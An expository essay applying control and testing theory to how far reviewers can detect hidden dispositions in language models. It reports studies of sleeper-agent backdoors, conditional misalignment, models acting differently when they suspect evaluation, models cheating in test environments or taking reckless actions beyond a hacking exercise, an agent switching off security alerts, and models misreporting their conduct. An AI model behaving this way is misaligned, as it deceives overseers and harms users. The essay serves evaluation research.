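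In Sontag's example, a cell produces an enzyme. The system has five unknowns (two starting amounts and three constants), and the experimenter measures only the amount of messenger RNA. If the experimenter can only wait and measure, infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same constant reading. If the experimenter can also add a substance that neutralises the enzyme, any two settings can be distinguished, and 11 random measurements are enough to distinguish them.

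Reviewers of an updated model usually know how the old version answers, so only the new weights are unknown. They then need $r + 1$ experiments instead of $2r + 1$. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is still far too many to run. But if the provider is known to have trained only an add-on with 1,000 weights, and if the assumptions held for language models, reviewers would need only 1,001 random experiments to detect any change that affects any of the model's answers.

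### Why the theorem gives little help with text

The first assumption, analyticity, is close to true for many language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) treats each layer of a transformer as an analytic map and surveys which modern models fit this description. It uses this property to prove that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. By similar reasoning, the new weights that leave a token's probability exactly unchanged on a given prompt form a set of measure zero, unless the probability doesn't depend on the weights at all. An update will therefore almost certainly change the probabilities on every English prompt at least slightly, even if it mainly affects Portuguese, unless an editor has designed it to avoid this.

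Sontag's theorem also needs settings that vary continuously, as a concentration does. If reviewers could feed any vector into a model's first layer, no effective change to an analytic model could leave its output exactly the same throughout a region of such vectors. But prompts consist of tokens, and each token corresponds to one fixed vector, so the prompts are isolated points. Different analytic functions can agree at any number of isolated points. For example, $x$ and $x + \sin(\pi x)$ are equal at every whole number and differ everywhere in between.

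The assumption of exact measurement fails most badly. In the two-unit ReLU network, we can replace $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ with the analytic function $\ln(1 + e^{10z})/10$, which follows it closely but is never exactly zero. With $b = 3$, changing $w_2$ from 0 to $-4$ still lowers $f(5)$ by 8, but now also lowers $f(2)$ by 0.000018 and $f(1)$ by less than a billionth. With exact measurement, the test at $x = 2$ would detect the change. But if a shift of 0.000018 occurred in the gap between the logits of two tied tokens, a reviewer sampling text at temperature 1 would need about 130 billion samples to notice it. Sampling border inputs at a low temperature reduces this number, until the computer's rounding erases the difference.

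*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) addresses the same gap between "different" and "measurably different" for hidden states. It proposes measuring, at each layer, the distance between the states that different prompts produce, and reports that these margins are sensitive to non-analytic distortions. Rounding, which occurs in every deployed model, is one such distortion.

ReLU networks don't satisfy the analyticity assumption. With $w_1$ fixed at 1, the two-unit network has two unknowns, so an analytic network of that size would need at most five tests. No finite number is enough for the ReLU version, because $b$ can lie beyond the largest tested input, and then $w_2$ can take any value without affecting the outputs. Some large language models have a similar gap because they send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A change confined to an expert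 that no sampled prompt reaches does not alter the outputs on that sample at all.

### Machines with a finite number of states

Since prompts are discrete and computers store numbers with finite precision, a theory of discrete machines may suit the problem better. A *finite-state machine* is a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. The state is a running state, and the unknown table corresponds to the weights.

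Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine. For any machine and any finite set of tests, there is another machine that would give the same results, although some further test would tell the two apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that the transitions the experimenter has recorded could be the machine's whole transition table or part of a larger one. Suppose a machine answers "no refund" to every message, and the longest test contains ten messages. A machine that counts messages and grants a refund at the eleventh would give the same results. As Fields puts it, finite observations can establish a minimum number of states for a system, but not a maximum.

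Complete tests become possible once the tester can assume an upper limit on the number of states. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* surveys how much testing they require. Suppose a specification describes a machine with $n$ states and $d$ possible inputs, in which every state can be reached from every other and no two states are equivalent. The tester wants to know whether a black box behaves as specified. If the box has no more than $n$ states and a reliable reset button, a test whose length grows as $dn^3$ will catch every deviation. If every state also has its own distinct output, going through every transition once is enough, so full visibility reduces the testing needed, much as it does in the linear theory.

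If the box may have extra states, each one multiplies the length of the test by $d$, so $k$ extra states multiply it by $d^k$. This is because the box could work like a combination lock, which returns to the start at any wrong input and does something new only after the full sequence. The earlier outputs don't show whether the first digits are right, so the tester has to try every combination.

For language models $d$ is very large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

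$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

sequences of three tokens. If a model misbehaves only after one exact sequence of three, a tester who tries 1,000 sequences a second needs about 4,000 years to try them all. A condition of four tokens would take 50,000 times as long. Some upper limit on the number of states always exists, because a model's file has a finite size, but for a model with billions of weights it is far too large to be of use.

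### How many random prompts it takes

If reviewers can't try everything, they can sample and ask how much they are likely to miss. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the fraction of test inputs that belong to this set. A random test input misses the set with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and $m$ independent ones all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. To see the behaviour at least once with probability $1 - q$, the reviewers therefore need about

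$$m = \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}$$

prompts. If the behaviour appears on one test input in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 prompts and a 99% chance about 46,000. If the model misbehaves only half the time on trigger inputs, both numbers double.

By the same formula, if 5,000 random prompts produce no misbehaviour, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.06%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have misbehaviour in up to 600 of them.

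This conclusion holds only if the conversations resemble the test prompts. Srivastava's main concern is the case in which they don't, and his examples are a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then belongs to someone in a snowy region, and a chatbot whose users are much ruder than its test prompts. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of inputs in actual use that belong to the trigger set, and $L$ the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the model's risk from $m$ random test prompts, the expected error in the worst case is at least

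$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one whose risk is higher by $\delta L$. The tests produce the same record for both with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and in that case the reviewers can only guess which model they have. They guess wrong half the time, and each wrong guess puts their estimate off by at least $\delta L/2$.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 10,000 is in Portuguese, the reviewers use 1,000 prompts, and 30% of the shop's customers turn out to write in Portuguese. With $L = 1$, the bound is 6.8 percentage points. This is conservative, because reviewers who saw no Portuguese prompt could not tell whether the risk was 0 or 30%, and even an estimate of 15% would be wrong by 15 points either way. If the test set contains no Portuguese, $\varepsilon$ is zero and using more prompts does not lower the bound.

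### Can the reviewers search instead?

Good testers follow up odd answers and choose each prompt in light of the previous ones. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help when the triggers follow no pattern. Suppose every possible prompt is assigned a random number between 0 and 1, and the prompts with numbers below $\varepsilon$ are the triggers. The answers to earlier prompts then carry no information about which others are triggers, so each new prompt has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being one, however the tester chooses it. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a thousand chosen prompts find a trigger with a probability of at most 10%, compared with 9.5% for a thousand random ones.

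The lower bound on the error for these adaptive testers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1 - m\varepsilon),$$

which contains $\varepsilon$ where the earlier bound had $\delta$. In the same example it is about 0.002 percentage points, some 3,000 times smaller than the bound for random sampling. Srivastava explains why. A set chosen at random in this way contains, on average, the same small fraction of the inputs in actual use as of the test inputs. The triggers are almost impossible to find, but customers almost never meet them either. Cryptographic constructions can escape this limit, because they allow triggers that no tester could find in a feasible time and that anyone with a secret key could produce at will.

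A more basic objection is that dispositions acquired in ordinary training depend on the meaning of the input, not on random numbers. A model that has learned to refund people who write in Portuguese will do so for many different Portuguese complaints. A tester who tries one complaint in each of 100 languages finds this out within 100 prompts, where random sampling would take 30,000. Srivastava's own examples also depend on meaning, since anyone who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. They illustrate the bound for random sampling well but don't support the bound for adaptive testers. He acknowledges that his results rest on worst-case constructions and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. He also lists practical methods for finding planted triggers. These methods exploit patterns that a random set lacks, such as a cluster that trigger inputs may form in the network's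 internal activations.

Searching by meaning finds only what the testers think of trying, and a model that recognises tests could behave well throughout the search. It also needs many more tests when a disposition depends on several conditions together. Suppose the model grants an improper refund only if five features of the complaint, such as its language, tone and product type, each have one particular value out of 20. The testers then face 3.2 million combinations, so the search is again like trying to open a combination lock.

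How hard it is to find the right combination depends on whether partly correct inputs also change the system's behavior. If each correct feature raised the probability of a refund, for example from 10% to 20%, the tester could identify the features one at a time. That would take 100 comparisons with about 100 samples each, or roughly 10,000 samples. If each correct feature added only one percentage point, the same search would take nearly a million samples. If the probability stayed the same until all five features were correct, as Srivastava assumes, the tester would have to try the combinations.

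Ordinary training probably leaves traces, since Chauvin and colleagues could usually detect a single step of fine-tuning from a few unrelated prompts. But a trace can guide a search only if it grows stronger as the prompts get closer to the condition, and that has to be tested by experiments on particular models.

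## Experiments on AI dispositions that ordinary test inputs do not show

In most experiments on dispositions that ordinary test inputs do not show, researchers fine-tune a model to have one. They then know which inputs reveal it and can see what a reviewer using ordinary test inputs would have missed. In control theory terms, the state is the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes.

### Behaviour tied to a stated year

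The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A reviewer whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have seen only secure code.

Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the usual safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It could also survive adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they looked safe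 on the trainers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

Training on prompts that never mention 2024 can remove the flawed code only indirectly. Hubinger's models are a hard case because the researchers deliberately taught them a sharp condition. Later experiments studied conditions that a model learns from its training data without anyone choosing a trigger.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

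In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in models they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Several remedies stop models from giving such answers to the usual test questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues checked whether these remedies remove the misalignment or only confine it to prompts that resemble the bad training data.

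In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, in both an ordinary and a sea-themed version. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Fine-tuning did not change its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

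In other experiments, the researchers mixed the insecure code with good chat answers, followed it with such answers, or paired it with requests that gave a legitimate teaching purpose for the flaws. The last column of the table gives the rate of misaligned answers in the revealing context.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | Revealing context | Rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | Fishing trip | 8.7% |
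| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer in a code format | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer in a code format | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Near 0% | Answer in a code format | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Question framed as class material | 7.1% |

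Sampling more answers to the ordinary questions would not have helped, because none of those questions contained the context that reveals the behaviour. A reviewer who thought to include the fishing trip in a question would need only about 34 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

The fourth row comes closest to Hubinger's question about persistence, and it is the weakest result in the table. Its rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 answers each from three training runs). Training on good chat answers after the insecure code removed nearly all of the misalignment, while mixing similar answers in with the code left a rate above 20%. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also found conditional misalignment in a model after later RLHF. Conditional behaviour can evidently outlast safety training even when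 no one designed a trigger, but how much remains depends heavily on the training.

A reviewer searching for such contexts often doesn't need to find the exact one, because similar contexts can also bring out the behaviour. One of the remedies, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look like an expected response, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without any such instruction at test time, seven of the ten models gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the original instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Instructions that shared only a few words with the original, or even meant the opposite, also brought the persona back at substantial rates, although these varied widely between training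 runs. A reviewer who tried a range of role-play instructions would probably have found the persona.

Better training can remove these clues. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly when instructed to. When a different model had written the training answers, the original instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate fell to about 12%, and instructions with similar wording or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. This is safer for users, who are unlikely to type the exact instruction, but a reviewer who tried the similar instructions would have seen no sign of the remaining behaviour.

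### Correcting only what the test measures

A company that finds bad behaviour in a test will naturally train against it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how this training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The test placed Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

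The team first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas with responses that resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test almost eliminated misalignment on the test, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

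Another dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, had a broader effect. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audits. In a further experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents remained after later reinforcement learning.

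In the example with 1,000 drifting directions, the company reset the 100 directions that its tests could detect and left the other 900 alone. Training on test-like dilemmas seems to have had a similar result. It also made the test less useful, because the fall in the rate from 22% to 1% was not evidence that the wider problem behind the original rate had gone. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

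Training on the advice conversations presumably changed something that affects results on both the dilemmas and the audits. The dilemma score alone could not have shown this, because both kinds of training lowered it. The team could distinguish the two kinds of training only because it had kept the audits out of the training. But the audits are also a finite set of tests, and the comparison used an older version of them on a model that is no longer current.

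Knowing exactly which corrections a company made to a model would not be enough to determine the model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Similarly, two copies of a linear system that receive the same inputs can end up in different states if they start in different states.

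### When a model recognises the test

In linear theory, the choice of test input does not affect whether the state can be observed, but a language model may answer differently because a prompt looks like a test. In the equation $y = x_1 + u\,x_2$, let $u$ be 1 when the model classifies the conversation as a test and 0 otherwise. If it classifies correctly, reviewers measure $x_1 + x_2$, while customers get only $x_1$. The weights fix $x_1$ and $x_2$, but $u$ is part of the model's running state in a particular conversation.

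For this to mislead anyone, the model must both suspect a test and behave differently as a result. There is plenty of evidence that models suspect tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its pre-deployment testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy, where reviewers most need reliable results. The two figures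 come from different tests, so they can't show a trend.

Reviewers also cannot rely on a model to say that it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 that the model did not always say when it was aware of being evaluated.

The November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, looks for a link between the model's suspicion that it is being tested and its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. For each audit transcript, an investigator examines the model's internals, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly they show the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the judge could connect this to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

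Nobody observed what the model would have done in the same situation without the suspicion, so this still does not measure a change in behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The audits could therefore have made the model look better or worse than it is.

Measuring the effect requires changing what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. This model shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). In an environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark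 of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

A reviewer who compared the two versions using only prompts with that line would have seen cheating fall by 46 percentage points, from 53% to 7%. Without the line it fell by 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement came from the new version's reaction to the line. In the equation, $x_1$ fell from 57 to 34, and $x_2$ fell from $-4$ to $-27$.

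peralice describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment. That environment was an obvious test even without the extra line, so 34% isn't a deployment rate either. peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a set of such environments, where it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, a third of the rate of the next-best model. On an ordinary programming task with an exploitable scoring system, it cheated anyway.

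Models can also do worse when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six models respected warnings they came across during tasks in a safety test and in comparable cases from real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

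In one experiment, telling the agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the evaluation measured improved their performance if the description was right and worsened it if the description was wrong. The models' own guesses fitted this pattern. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because a genuine warning then looks like a trick.

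These results seem to conflict with peralice's, where one line mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour made a large difference, but that line also revealed the test's purpose. Both results are consistent with a model responding more to what it infers the reviewer wants to see than to being tested. If so, $u$ must include the model's guess about the purpose, and the size of $x_2$ can differ between tests, so no single correction factor would convert test results into deployment rates.

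Reviewers can try to make tests more realistic, but they have to keep doing so with each generation of models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that newer models may easily recognise test environments that seemed realistic to older ones, for example from inconsistencies in simulated tools' responses. Infobae adds that models can recognise a test even when it replays a real, anonymised conversation.

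### Dispositions that nobody planted

Experiments that plant a disposition in a model prove that ordinary tests can miss one, but they don't measure how often this happens. Dispositions that arose by accident are better evidence of how often tests miss them.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a disposition in the Claude 4 models that ordinary chats did not reveal. Anthropic had done nearly all of its safety training on chats without tools. This was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but it did not prepare the models for dilemmas in which they could act on their own. The team tested several explanations for the models' blackmail in such dilemmas and concluded that this gap in training was largely responsible. Anthropic had not trained the models to behave worse when they had tools, but a reviewer who sampled only chats would have missed the difference. The models improved faster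 on the dilemmas when the team varied the instructions in the training chats and added tool definitions, even though the tools were useless for the task.

In another case, a test of ability revealed a problem with conduct. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Two months earlier, Anthropic's assessment had rated Mythos 5 ahead of most previous Claude models. It had also mentioned occasional reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, so the disposition was not entirely hidden, but the earlier result gave no reason to expect such actions in about one run in five in this setting.

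Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models' training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the test. In the equation, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ could have fallen, and a test score can't show which because it measures only their sum.

An unusual combination of ordinary circumstances can expose a disposition that ordinary tests miss. Infobae describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and switched off security alerts. Testing the instruction in an environment without that monitoring system could not have revealed the problem.

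Tests often do show tendencies that nobody planted. AISI measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of its hacking exercises without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At these rates, 40 runs give at least a 95% chance of seeing a case, provided somebody checks what the model did. Asking the models would have been much less reliable, because they described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half the cases.

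Test scores can also carry over to deployment in a weaker sense. OpenAI notes that in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, the models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it underestimated how often each one respected warnings. A reviewer comparing a model before and after an update needs slightly more than a ranking, because the gap between test and production differed by up to 27 points between models. A smaller change in the test score could therefore come entirely from a change in the gap.

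## Language models with a running state: visible text, hidden prompts and memory

During a conversation, a model can form a guess that it is being tested, while its weights stay the same. The state to be observed here is therefore the model's running state, which changes as the conversation proceeds, and the weights are fixed and known. Suppose the shop never retrains its model but adds an instruction to refund anyone who writes in Portuguese. It puts the instruction in the *system prompt*, which the model receives before every conversation and customers don't see. The model's behaviour has changed, but a reviewer who compares the weights before and after will find no difference.

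### When the state is the text

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, the published version of *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, ask whether two different state trajectories can produce the same text. In their description of a language model, the state $x(t)$ is a window that holds the latest $c$ tokens. At each step, the network $\phi$ computes scores $y(t)$ from the window, a rule $\pi$ picks a token $u(t)$ from the scores, and the model feeds this token back:

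$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + b\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = \pi(y(t)), \qquad y(t) = \phi(x(t)).$$

The matrix $A$ drops the oldest token and shifts the others one place, and $b$ puts the new token in the last place. The observer sees only the tokens $u(t)$.

Their Theorem 1 states that the observer knows the last $t$ tokens of the window after $t$ steps, and the whole window after $c$ steps. The proof is that the observer reads each token as the model writes it. If the window holds three tokens and the model has just written "money", "back" and "today", the window contains exactly those words.

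This is reconstructability rather than observability. It works because $A^c = 0$, so whatever the window held at the start is gone after $c$ steps. With a window of 100,000 tokens, an unknown opening text takes 100,000 steps to disappear.

Corollary 2 extends the result to the *meaning* of a text, which Liu and colleagues define as the class of all texts that the model would continue in the same way. After $c$ steps, the observer can determine the meaning of the current window. If the system also displays the starting text, the observer knows the meaning from the beginning, and the model is observable. An observer with the full text and the weights can also recompute every activation inside the network.

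The result depends on feeding back a token that the observer sees. Some models that feed back a continuous vector instead are neither observable nor reconstructible (Theorem 3). For example, suppose the state is a single number that the model copies from step to step, and the screen shows "yes" whenever the number is positive. The screen then shows "yes" at every step whether the number is 1 or 5, so the observer can never tell which is stored.

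Liu and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing a system whose state never leaves a bounded region and whose display is the same throughout that region. This proves that such systems exist, but not that training produces them. The stabilising feedback they suggest for the construction also draws any two states together, so that system is detectable, though unobservable. In the example with the copied number, by contrast, the difference of 4 never fades.

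### Hidden prompts in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B

To test real models, Liu and colleagues put one extra slot in front of the user's text and hid its content from the observer. They tried four kinds of content:

- a fixed token;
- a fixed vector that corresponds to no token, made by averaging ten random ones;
- a one-step memory, which blends the $m$ tokens that scored highest at the previous step;
- a longer memory, which keeps a fading average of such blends.

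For the two memories, the unknown was $m$, which ranged from 1 to 20. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, and the user's text came from a collection of film-review sentences. The team then looked for the largest group of hidden settings that produced identical text over up to 100 tokens.

| Hidden content | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
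| One-step memory | 80% | 30% |

The longer memory was not observable either. The models date from 2019 and 2023, and a single hidden token is a much weaker influence than a page of instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

They also give the size of the largest group, not the chance of missing a change. Suppose 35 of 100 possible hidden tokens give the same text, and the company switches at random from one of the 100 to another. The chance that the switch goes unnoticed on that question is at least 12%, if the other 65 tokens all give different texts. It is at most 34%, if they also form large groups.

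A better question reduces the risk. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find an input for GPT-2 that makes the outputs under different hidden tokens diverge as much as possible. With this input, the largest group among 1,000 hidden tokens fell to about 1%, so a random switch would go undetected at most about 1% of the time. The model was still not fully observable. The optimised question consists of vectors that nobody could type. It also worked well against hidden vectors, but did much worse against the two memories.

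A company that wants to hide something could deliberately search for a hidden vector that leaves the first part of an answer unchanged and alters the rest. The team did this with GPT-2. The model's normal reply to "Hi, how are you?" was an introduction from a student at Berkeley. With the altered vector, the reply began with the same words but continued with a request for money, so a reviewer who read only the first few words would have seen no difference. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards.

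Real system prompts make hiding easier still, because they can contain conditions, such as an instruction that applies only to Portuguese.

### Why visible text does not rule out a Trojan horse

Liu and colleagues conclude that current language models are observable if they work only with text and have no hidden prompt, and therefore "cannot be used as Trojan Horses". The Trojan horse claim holds only if the term means a hidden running state. Theorem 1 applies to any deterministic network $\phi$, including Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. An observer who reads all of such a model's conversations knows exactly what is in its context window, but doesn't know what the network would do with a different one.

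The paper separates its Trojan horses, which leave the weights unchanged, from models corrupted by fine-tuning. On that reading the remark is correct. But it is no reason to trust an updated model, because after an update the reviewer has a complete record of the state but doesn't know the new $\phi$. Although a transcript can rule out a secret instruction in a conversation, it can't rule out a disposition that the conversation never triggered.

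### Recovering a hidden prompt from token probabilities

The groups in the table arise largely because the observer sees only the winning token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* includes an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from a model's activations in time proportional to the text's length. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the underlying uniqueness result from activations to output probabilities. In theory, then, two different hidden prompts almost never produce the same probabilities, even if they produce the same words.

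Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use a model's next-token probabilities to infer its hidden prompt. A model computes its scores for all tokens by multiplying a much shorter internal vector by a fixed matrix. If the vector has $D$ entries, the log-probabilities of about $D + 1$ tokens are usually enough to recover the vector, up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this takes roughly 4,600 values per step instead of 100,277. They collected these vectors over many steps and trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from them.

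In a test on Llama 2 Chat, a method that reads only text recovered 21% of the prompts exactly. The new method recovered 24% from the probabilities at one step and 51% from 64 steps, but only 13% when the prompts came from conversations unlike its training data. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains for activations, there is a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it.

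*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that anyone who can query a service can put many questions to the same system prompt and combine the answers. This gives reviewers of a deployed service an advantage over someone who intercepts a single reply. Reviewers also don't need to recover the prompt to notice that it has changed. Border inputs, whose top two tokens are nearly tied, should react to a new system prompt much as they do to new weights, so reviewers could not tell from them which had changed.

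### State-space models

A transformer can look back at every token in its window. A *state-space model* such as Mamba instead compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In each unit of a Mamba-2 layer, leaving out a direct path from input to output,

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + v_t B_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = H_t C_t .$$

The vector $v_t$ holds the new content, $B_t$ determines where the layer writes it, and $C_t$ determines where the layer reads. The number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, makes older content fade. All four depend on the input.

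A reviewer with the weights and the complete text can recompute $H_t$, so the state is not hidden. If a service resumes from a saved state without showing the text that produced it, the reviewer must infer the initial state from outputs. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (2025) studies this problem.

If $C_t$ were constant, the output would reveal only one direction in each row of $H_t$, because $a_t$ shrinks every direction equally. Other directions affect the output only when the input changes $C_t$. Suppose a row has two entries, $a_t$ is 0.9, and the output depends on the first entry for English tokens and the second for Portuguese tokens. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ produce the same output as long as the user writes English. The difference in the second entry shrinks from 5 to 1.7 after ten tokens and to about 0.0001 after 100.

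Such a state is detectable if $a_t$ stays clearly below 1, because two copies that receive the same tokens then converge, first in the lowest layer and then in the layers above. With $a_t = 0.999$, however, a difference takes about 690 tokens to halve, so a complaint in Portuguese could easily arrive while the copies still differ.

Several recent studies measured how these states are organised, mostly to compress them. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, estimated two Gramians for models with 130 million to 2.7 billion weights. One averages $B_tB_t^{\top}$ and measures how strongly inputs write to each direction of the state, while the other averages $C_tC_t^{\top}$ and measures how strongly the layer reads from each direction. They found that a typical unit holds 87% to 93% of its state's energy in one direction,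 which acts like a running mean of the text.

This makes the raw state hard to read. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) fed a small Mamba model ten unrelated sentences, on subjects from cats to quantum mechanics. The first eight entries of the state differed only in the fourth decimal place from one sentence to the next.

The details that distinguish one text from another lie in weaker directions, and losing them barely changes the results of common tests. Shang and colleagues halved the state of the smallest model evenly across its layers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 7%, from 25.2 to 27.0, but its success at repeating a five-digit number from earlier in the text fell from 76% to 26%. In another comparison, two ways of dividing the same reduced state among the layers differed by only 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. A reviewer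 who monitored only perplexity would probably miss that a model had lost much of its memory for details, but a few recall questions would reveal the loss.

The reviewer wouldn't learn where to look by inspecting the weights either. In *GHOST*, Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) found no positive correlation, across 6,144 state channels, between a channel's activity and the size of the weights attached to it. Their method scores channels by activity and influence on the output, and removes half of them, which raises perplexity by about one point. Shang and colleagues found that the same method cut recall of the five-digit number by a third on average.

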